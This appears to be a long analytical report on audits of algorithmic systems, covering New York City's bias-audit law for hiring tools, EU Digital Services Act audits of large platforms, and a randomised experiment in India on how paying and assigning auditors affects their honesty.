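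BABL AI published the criteria it applied, which few auditors do. If a ratio falls below four-fifths (0.8), the company must offer a justification based on the likely causes, so a tool with a low ratio could still pass. The criteria also allow a company to infer applicants' race or sex if it justifies the method, although DCWP forbids inferred data in these audits. BABL AI's report does not show whether Harver used inferred data.

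The city's rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is sensible for very small groups, but it can also change the ratios for other groups. In the pymetrics audit, Native American women had the highest selection rate of any combined group, at 64.5%, but they were only 138 of more than 280,000 applicants. With them excluded, Black men became the reference group at 58.1%, and Hispanic men had a ratio of 0.92. Measured against Native American women, that ratio would have been 0.83.

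Missing data are a bigger problem. The table for sex in the same audit covers 283,256 people and the table for race only 157,198, so the race of at least 126,000 applicants was unknown. The tables don't show whether those applicants fared better or worse than the rest. Harver's cover note nevertheless describes the tools as "fair and unbiased", although BABL AI stated that it had not certified the model as "bias-free".

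Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half of them. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assigned all the applicants with missing data to one group at a time and supposed first that the tool had selected all of them, then none. Under the worst assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8, though the researchers accept that such an extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still a large share of results that could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the missing data.

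Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, and some of it was worthless as evidence. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. A summary based on such data can fill in all the required columns and still contain no information about how the tool treats people.

### What auditors told researchers

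For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part, so the interviews show what problems occurred but not how common they were.

The auditors' main difficulty was getting data. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the records, and some resisted handing them over because of trade secrets, privacy or nondisclosure agreements. One auditor described the vendor as the "only adversarial" party and had to press it hard. Some clients had no demographic data, and auditors said that people in the field often guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, which the city bans. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the national population is.

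The auditor who had pressed the vendor also complained that DCWP's guidance barely covers how to sample the data. This person said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do so, but an outsider with only the posted table could not detect it.

The same auditor objected to the metric itself. Analysts of adverse impact normally choose the protected group before they look at the data, but under the city's formula the reference group is whichever group did best, which is known only afterwards. Having more small groups makes it more likely that one of them does best by chance, which makes ordinary significance tests unreliable.

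The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as an auditor. DCWP does not approve or license auditors. Its rule excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either, though the client still pays the fee. Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits, which the rule does not appear to permit. Some auditors advised clients on reducing bias and saw no conflict in it. Others thought an auditor should only evaluate the tool, and two of them did not call themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice.

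The prescribed calculation is simple enough to automate, and Eticas has built software for it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and the reliability of the data among the problems encountered. Because the formula is public, a firm has little to keep secret and probably little to charge for. Two of the practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that wider advice on responsible AI paid better than helping with the audit.

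### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

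The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses. It also drew on a list whose compilers deliberately included employers already known to have posted audits. The 5% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for employers in general.

This figure is not a compliance rate, though. An employer without a visible audit may not use such tools, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, may be withholding an audit it has, or may have posted one where nobody can find it. An employer without a visible notice may have sent it by post or email, which the law allows. Only some of these cases break the law, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

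The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits the students had missed, and one said that, to comply, it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. One of the audits the students found included a long disclaimer in which the employer argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. A posted ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines of at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Several auditors told the research group that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not answer when the researchers asked about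 it.

The published results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. In a larger, later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between the two findings is smaller than it looks, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios and is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8. Still, the second finding shows that many employers post unfavourable figures.

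Even posted audits can disappear, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers or auditors overwrite the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement.

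Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found audits from 32 companies. DCWP checked those companies and identified one violation, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. All 32 had posted something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted nothing. It suggests that even an agency with legal powers can miss problems in a published summary that a more careful reader would find.

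DCWP had relied mainly on complaints and, according to the blog post, received two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line by posing as complainants. Only three of their 12 calls went to the right place, and one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working telephone line, applicants would struggle to know that they had something to complain about. The Comptroller found that the law let DCWP investigate on its own initiative, contrary to what Wright and colleagues had believed, but that DCWP rarely did so. The Comptroller also found that DCWP had made little use of the technical experts available in another city office.

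DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technical experts, review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It would not research why there were so few complaints or set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the Comptroller's 17 cases, though it said it might look at some of them, so it is still unclear whether they were real violations.

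The agency has since become more aggressive in general. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission. After his first ten months, the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told businesses to expect tougher and more sophisticated enforcement. The alert covers DCWP's work as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about bias audits. But it also reports that DCWP has more money and staff, which weakens the main reason DCWP gave the Comptroller for waiting for complaints.

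## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act prescribes almost no calculations, but it requires auditors to describe their criteria, tests, samples and thresholds, and the audited companies must publish the reports. New York City's law, by contrast, prescribes one calculation and leaves most other choices to the auditor, who has to explain few of them. As written, the EU rules come close to requiring the operational detail that a second auditor would need.

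The audit duty applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify. Its list includes Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Booking.com and Pornhub, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT as a search engine, as the law professor Steve Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). Under the Act's timetable, the first audit report on ChatGPT should be complete by about December 2027.

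Every year, each of these companies must have an independent auditor check whether it complies with the Act. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. Some, such as naming a contact point for the authorities, have little to do with AI. Others concern the algorithms that recommend posts, target advertisements and remove content. The broadest are in Articles 34 and 35, which require companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health.

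### Independence, assurance and materiality

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work. The audited company selects and pays its auditor, as in New York. It must also check that the auditor is independent and competent, because the regulation sets up no accreditation scheme. Fees may not depend on the result, and the auditor should not have sold the company related services, such as advice on complying with the Act or help with moderating content. A firm that audits the company's accounts may also carry out this audit. The company must give the auditor access to its data, systems, staff and premises, and may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

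Auditors must reach each conclusion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. The term comes from financial auditing and has no numerical definition.

Auditors must also set a materiality threshold, the point at which errors or breaches become serious enough to affect the conclusion. Suppose a platform has to confirm receipt of every report of illegal content, and the auditor finds 12 confirmations missing in a sample of 1,000. The platform fails if the threshold is 1% but passes if it is 2%. The regulation lets auditors choose the threshold and express it in numbers or words, but they must disclose it.

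The same public grading rule applies to every audit. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. "Positive with comments" means that the company complies, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the company's benchmarks. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

For every obligation, the report must include the criteria, the materiality threshold and the planned tests and analyses, along with any later changes. The auditor must justify the size of each sample and how it was chosen. The annexes should contain the contract and any test documentation and results, and the template has a place for the names of the team members and what each did.

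The regulation is weaker on audit criteria, which auditors base on the benchmarks that companies use to judge their own compliance. If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the regulation's preamble calls for a "positive with comments" opinion. The duty to test algorithms is also limited. Auditors must always test a company's internal controls, which are its procedures for staying compliant, but they have to test an algorithmic system itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. Otherwise they can rely on analysing information such as documentation and logs.

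### Publication and redaction

Companies have three months after the audit to publish the report, according to the summary of the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They also publish an "audit implementation report" on what they have done about the auditor's recommendations. The public version of the audit report may leave out information that could reasonably be considered confidential, but regulators receive the full text. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites the redacted public version of EY's report on Pinterest.

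Test results that the auditor has to annex may therefore reach the regulator but not the public. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that outsiders can do very little to check whether a trade secrecy claim is justified. It recommends that regulators make auditors list the documents they asked for and did not get. Vetted researchers can request data from the companies under a separate part of the Act, but most other readers have only the published reports.

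### YouTube's recommender system, from criterion to conclusion

Three of the four largest accounting firms (EY, KPMG and Deloitte) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 reports and finds that on systemic risks the auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether the company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes the reports in enough detail to show how auditors handled one obligation, the duty to assess how a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, contributes to systemic risks.

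Under the Commission's regulation, the auditor judges whether the company identified such risks "appropriately" and rated their probability and severity properly, so somebody has to decide what "appropriately" means. In its report on Facebook, EY copied the text of the Act as the audit criterion and added Meta's own definition of a term where Meta had one. Under its contract with Meta, which is appended to the report, EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". Holznagel found no instance in which EY gave its own interpretation of the Act or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

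EY reported that it had inspected the "scoring criteria, thresholds, and rationale" behind YouTube's rating of each risk. It also reported inspecting the recommender system's documentation and code, and determining that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube had published. Journalists and academics almost never get this access. But in describing these checks, EY did not state what the scoring criteria and thresholds were, how much of the code it read, or what would have counted as a mismatch. Comparing the code with the published parameters can show that YouTube describes its system accurately, but not whether the system promotes harmful videos.

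According to Albert, only X received negative conclusions on its systemic risk duties, and auditors withheld conclusions only for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY's conclusions on YouTube's systemic risk duties must therefore have been positive, with or without comments. Yet near the start of its YouTube report, EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

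Holznagel reads this as a "white flag". But EY also said that it had examined the algorithms as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance, so it may only have meant that it was not vouching for them beyond that. Either way, EY's assurance covered only YouTube's assessment of the recommender system, not the system itself. A second auditor could ask YouTube for the same documents, but would have to decide independently what to look for in them and what to count as a failure.

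EY described its tests of simpler obligations in just as little detail. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and saw that Facebook sent a confirmation. EY did not say whether it had tried different devices, kinds of account or types of report. The Act also requires large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that this setting did not stay on after users chose it on Facebook and Instagram. EY did not mention the problem, though a few minutes of testing on a phone might have revealed it.

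The most precise figures in the reports are often the companies' own benchmarks. In the Facebook audit, Meta takes "timely" handling of a complaint to mean within 72 hours, and it first suspends users who "frequently" post illegal content after seven violations in a year, blocking them for 24 hours. Outsiders can argue that these thresholds are too lax, but the thresholds do not show at what point EY would have failed Meta.

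### The audits of Wikipedia and X

Two of the first 19 auditors were not large accounting firms. One of them, the London specialist Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Its *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act* says the audit finished in December 2024. Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024) report in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, that the audit found a breach involving the languages of the site's terms of use. Holistic AI considered the breach "non-material", meaning below the materiality threshold, so it did not lead to a negative conclusion. Wikipedia was the only service in the first round without a negative conclusion.

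A year later, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service, 23%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Albert found that only X and AliExpress had changed auditors, so Holistic AI evidently did both of Wikipedia's audits. The percentage may be inflated, because the auditor graded whole articles of the Act and KPMG counted each grade once for every obligation in the article, but that does not explain why Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to several. In at least this case, a specialist firm gave a paying client much worse marks the second time.

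FTI Consulting audited X and was the most critical auditor of the first round. It disclosed some of its criteria, such as the readability tests and benchmark it used to judge whether X's terms were written in plain language. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation influence systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. FTI also objected that X leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and treated this policy only as a safeguard without considering that it might be a source of risk.

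X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same points and might reach different conclusions. It then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. The Act allows a change of auditor, and some other EU rules on auditing require one periodically, so the switch does not prove that X wanted an easier audit. But X's latest audit does not repeat FTI's negative conclusions on systemic risk, although BDO did not find that X had fixed the problems.

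BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any obligation that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. For this reason, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, although it said that Meta had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding conclusions, and FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can reach one during an investigation. The practice leaves readers without an auditor's conclusion in cases where regulators already suspect a breach.

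### Counts of conclusions in 2024 and 2025

KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, compared the first round with the 23 reports published in late 2025. The overall opinions are not very informative, because one failed obligation is enough to make an opinion negative. In 2025, 19 services received a negative opinion, the pornography site Stripchat a positive one and Snapchat a positive one with comments. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of the Commission's investigations. X also had many obligations under investigation and, by KPMG's account, no negative conclusions, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion. That does not fit the Commission's regulation, which requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion.

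Counts for individual obligations are more informative. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6% and positive ones with comments from 17% to 15%. These figures must exclude obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion, because the three categories add up to 100% each year. The share of positive conclusions therefore rises when an auditor gives no conclusion on an obligation that received a negative one the year before, as BDO did for X. The second round also included four services that auditors had not examined before.

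KPMG's figures for 2025 differ widely between obligations:

| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems and other factors affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Notify people of decisions on content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

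Auditors gave many negative conclusions on companies' duties to notify people, where they can check whether a message went out on time and explained how to appeal. They gave few on systemic risks, where they mostly made comments or withheld a conclusion. The difference may arise because auditors fail companies mainly where the law sets a concrete test. It is possible, but less likely, that companies are better at assessing risks than at sending notifications.

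In 2024, between 13% and 25% of audit conclusions on the obligations specific to recommender systems were negative, and in 2025 none were. These obligations require companies to describe the system's main parameters and to offer an option without profiling, so a company can meet both with a recommender system that does a lot of harm. KPMG reports that many companies still give too little detail on how they weight the parameters.

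KPMG also found that auditors disclosed their methods unevenly, despite the common template. Some reports included a table of the methods used, while others did not consistently say, for each obligation, whether the auditor had tested the company's internal controls or examined the outcomes directly.

### Accounting firms, subcontractors and deadlines

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, published before the first audit reports, predicted much of this. It argues that the Act hands scrutiny of algorithms to an industry whose habits and commercial interests will decide what gets tested. The large accounting firms have long insisted that their own professional judgement should decide how they audit. They prefer standardised procedures they can repeat for many clients, but judging a platform's effect on elections or children requires methods designed for the case.

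The paper finds that the rules leave room for these firms to favour their clients. The sentence that allows a company's financial auditor to do this audit as well was not in the Commission's first draft. A firm with both contracts has more to lose from displeasing the client. The way benchmarks are set also makes for a cosy relationship, because the company proposes a standard, the auditor comments on it, and over the years they settle on one both accept. Companies could also look for an auditor whose benchmarks suit them.

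Subcontracting is another concern. An accounting firm that lacks the skills to examine a recommender system may hire a specialist. The platform is supposed to check that the specialist is independent, but depends on the accounting firm for much of the information. The specialist may soften its criticism to get more work from the accounting firm, or the accounting firm may play down the criticism in the final report. The paper bases this concern partly on research into financial audits of multinational groups, where lead auditors struggle to supervise the firms that audit each subsidiary. It gives no example from an audit under the Act.

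Time pressure could narrow the audits too. The auditor has to cover a full year of a service that changes constantly, and the regulation leaves the timetable to the company and the auditor. If time is short, reading the company's documents is easier than designing experiments. The paper therefore recommends that the rules include at least a framework for how long an audit should take.

The published reports support some of these predictions. The large firms got most of the work, and EY adopted Meta's definitions. The paper also predicted that auditors would use a clause that lets them leave out an element if they explain why, and that they would cite the difficulty of the question. Auditors have left out important elements, but they usually cite an investigation by the Commission instead. The worry that large firms would avoid negative reports seems overstated, since 18 of the first 19 services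 received at least one negative conclusion. The arguments about subcontracting and deadlines are plausible but still lack direct evidence.

### The auditors' objections to vague criteria

Auditors and platforms had warned the Commission that the law was too vague to audit against. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called the scope of the audits "broad and vague" in its *draft feedback DSA Delegated Regulation on audits* (2023). It said professional standards forbid auditors to give legal advice, so they cannot decide what an undefined obligation means. It also said the reports would be hard to compare if each auditor chose its own method. The audit firm Forvis Mazars also asked for common criteria, and said auditors should not be responsible for defining them or for setting materiality thresholds, samples and tests.

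Platforms also objected to the level of assurance. Google expected auditors to interpret "reasonable" assurance inconsistently in such a new field. Booking.com argued that other industries generally reserve this standard for highly quantitative matters. An auditor can count missing notifications but has no comparable way to be highly confident that a company has properly assessed its effect on public debate.

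Holznagel accepts that the regulation is ambiguous, but argues that the Act tells auditors to assess compliance, which they cannot do without deciding what the law requires. Different auditors might then disagree, as lower courts do, and he thinks this would help settle what the law means. His argument has force because an auditor that refuses to interpret the Act leaves the interpretation to the company it audits. When EY declines to say what "timely" means, for example, Meta's definition becomes the standard. Still, the auditors' request for common criteria is reasonable, and meeting it would make their conclusions easier to compare.

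The Commission gave more guidance on one subject, the protection of minors, in its July 2025 guidelines. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Unlike X, Pornhub had kept its auditor after a negative conclusion. Some companies had not published their 2026 reports by 1 December, so it is too early to compare the totals with earlier years.

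On 4 December 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation for its evaluation of the whole Act, which it aims to complete by November 2027. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists several provisions for review, including those on complaint handling and codes of conduct, but does not mention the audits.

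## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment and its lessons for AI audits

New York City's law and the Digital Services Act both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as HireVue did when it hired ORCAA. Critics of this arrangement expect auditors to be lenient with companies that can replace them. Direct evidence from AI audits is scarce, because outsiders can seldom repeat the audits and compare results. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India.

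### Why leniency can pay

The argument against the model has four steps:

1. The auditee chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next time.
2. The auditor wants the client to come back, and may hope to sell it other services too.
3. People outside the contract cannot see how well the auditor did the work.
4. A lenient auditor therefore keeps its clients and seldom gets caught, while a strict one loses clients and gets little credit for being strict.

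Secrecy about methods makes the third step worse, because a reader who sees only "low risk" can't tell whether the tests were easy. If the auditor publishes its tests and thresholds, a competent reader can notice that they were. The client knows much more than outside readers do, because it answered the auditor's questions and read the full report.

A simple inequality captures the trade-off. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

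q × V > p × L

Leniency is profitable for an auditor when qV > pL. V is the profit the auditor expects from the client's future business, and q is how much more likely the client is to leave after a strict report than after a lenient one. L is what the auditor would lose if outsiders discovered the leniency, and p is the chance that they do. Suppose V is $500,000, q is 40 percentage points, and L is $5 million. Strictness then costs the auditor $200,000 on average, so leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 4%, and keeping the method secret lowers that chance.

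Real auditors also have consciences and professional standards, so the inequality describes a pressure on them but cannot predict what any one firm will do. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly auditors respond to that pressure.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different way of hiring and paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Auditors visit three times a year and measure pollutants in each plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

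Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300 at the time). Plants under this system that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

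The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers, working with the regulator, randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment:** The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
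- **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not expect the checks. The rounded figures below follow from the paper's estimates for all pollutants combined.

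| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (an estimate of false reports) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, the auditors' figures for soot and dust were especially implausible. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, but only 19% of plants were in that range in the back-checks. A reading just below the limit lets the plant pass and attracts less suspicion than a very low one.

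Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come merely from better auditors joining the new system. The paper cites an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but any bias the auditors in this experiment had shrank when the incentives changed.

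About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The difference came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped such readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

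The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under one and a half times. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave other plants much less reason to do so.

The researchers tested the four changes as a single package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors under the new system began reporting markedly more pollution just when the accuracy bonus started, but this is weaker evidence of the bonus's effect because no control group received the other three changes without it.

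Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If there were no back-checks, an auditor could collect a generous fee without measuring anything. Even with back-checks, auditors known for leniency would still win clients if they weren't assigned at random. In the inequality, random assignment and central payment reduce the business an auditor can lose by being strict, while back-checks raise the chance of discovery.

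The regulator kept much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which comes from the researchers' own network, also credits the experiment for the 2015 change. India adopted national rules for environmental audits in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that these rules also assign auditors at random but do not require anyone to publish the audit reports.

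### What carries over to AI audits

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, because their clients can switch to another firm, just as a textile plant could. Duflo and colleagues believe this problem exists in every market for third-party audits, though they caution that their measurements come from one reform in one state.

Under the old system, auditors misreported 29% of readings despite certification, limits on workload, compulsory rotation and the threat of being struck off. Similar safeguards for AI auditors may do little unless somebody checks their work.

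Back-checks are the hardest part of the experiment to copy. The limit on soot is a number in a regulation, and the engineering colleges measured soot with the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. To repeat an AI audit, a checker would need full details of how the auditor ran it and the same version of the system. An oversight body could recalculate New York's impact ratios from the employer's records, but it could not recalculate an auditor's judgement that a platform had properly assessed its effect on elections. If the auditor treats its method as a trade secret, the checker must first get access to it.

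Misconduct by AI auditors may also take a different form. Many of Gujarat's auditors invented readings, and a second measurement exposed them. An AI auditor can be lenient without writing anything false, by choosing an easy test, agreeing to a narrow scope or pooling data in a way that hides a problem. Repeating an easy test would give the same reassuring result, so back-checks of AI audits would have to cover the choice of test as well as the result.

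Random assignment also depends on having auditors who can replace one another. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, all certified for the same standard measurements. But a specialist in biological risks cannot simply take over an audit of hiring software. Auditors also need time to learn how a large company's systems work, and for complicated cases like this Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

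Finally, the plants cut their pollution because a regulator acted on bad results, whereas an employer in New York can post a bad result and carry on as before. The plants were also small or medium-sized businesses, and a regulator may find it harder to impose an auditor on one of the world's largest technology companies.

### Evidence from other industries

*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit schemes, from toy safety to nursing homes. In six of the ten it classes as third-party, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor. All six require some form of official accreditation, but only two require auditors to rotate. Most of the AI audits discussed so far used the same payment model without the accreditation.

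The paper warns that a nominally third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, the auditee decides what the auditor may examine, and little action is required after the audit. Payment is therefore only part of the problem. For example, pymetrics paid its auditors, but they kept the right to publish.

Some of the studies it reviews test the link between business and leniency directly. Car owners were much less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their vehicle, and owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones. Testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services passed more cars that should have failed. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that monitors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. But one study found that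 the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of the expert reports that auditors wrote for takeover targets.

*Outsider Oversight* overstates what the Gujarat experiment shows. It attributes the more accurate audits to paying auditors from a common pool of government money, but the researchers had raised the money for the study. The plants in the new system also had randomly assigned auditors, back-checks and, later, pay for accuracy. The experiment therefore supports changing the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show whether a pool alone would help.

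Two other papers sometimes cited on this subject offer little support for claims about it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a framework for internal (first-party) audits, so the paper is an odd source for claims about outside firms that depend on clients' fees. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, discuss incentives, but mainly those of the companies that build AI. They want audits to fit a company's policies and its employees' incentives, and warn that audits impose costs and that powerful companies may ignore the findings. Their list of 16 constraints on auditing includes a lack of clarity about "who audits whom". They recommend that governments authorise independent agencies to conduct audits, but do not discuss who should pay the agencies or whether their methods should be public.

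### Audit-washing

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu describe how companies can benefit from a weak audit. An audit that is inadequate or lacks clear standards falsely assures people that a company complies with laws and norms. The company takes credit for the scrutiny and may draw attention away from the harm. Goodman and Trehu call this "audit-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", and cite HireVue's publicity as an example.

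American regulators often require companies that have violated users' privacy to get outside assessments of their privacy programmes. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the period it covered. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a company can pass while breaking the law. EY used Meta's definitions in its audit of Facebook, which carries a similar risk.

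Auditors paid by the company they audit are not always lenient, though even a strict audit can serve as audit-washing. In 2018 Facebook commissioned and paid for a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the firm Relman Colfax. Their final report, in 2020, called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Murphy's standing with civil rights groups may have mattered more to her than repeat business from Facebook.

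But the auditors had no power to make Facebook change, and having someone else pay them would not have given them that power. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, called the findings "the beginning of the journey" and said the company would not make every change the auditors called for. Goodman and Trehu conclude that damage to Facebook's reputation was not enough to force the necessary reforms.

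### Reputation and the record of financial auditing

Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that auditors have to protect their reputations, because a report nobody believes is worthless to the client. A large firm with many clients has the most to lose, since one exposed failure can damage all its business.

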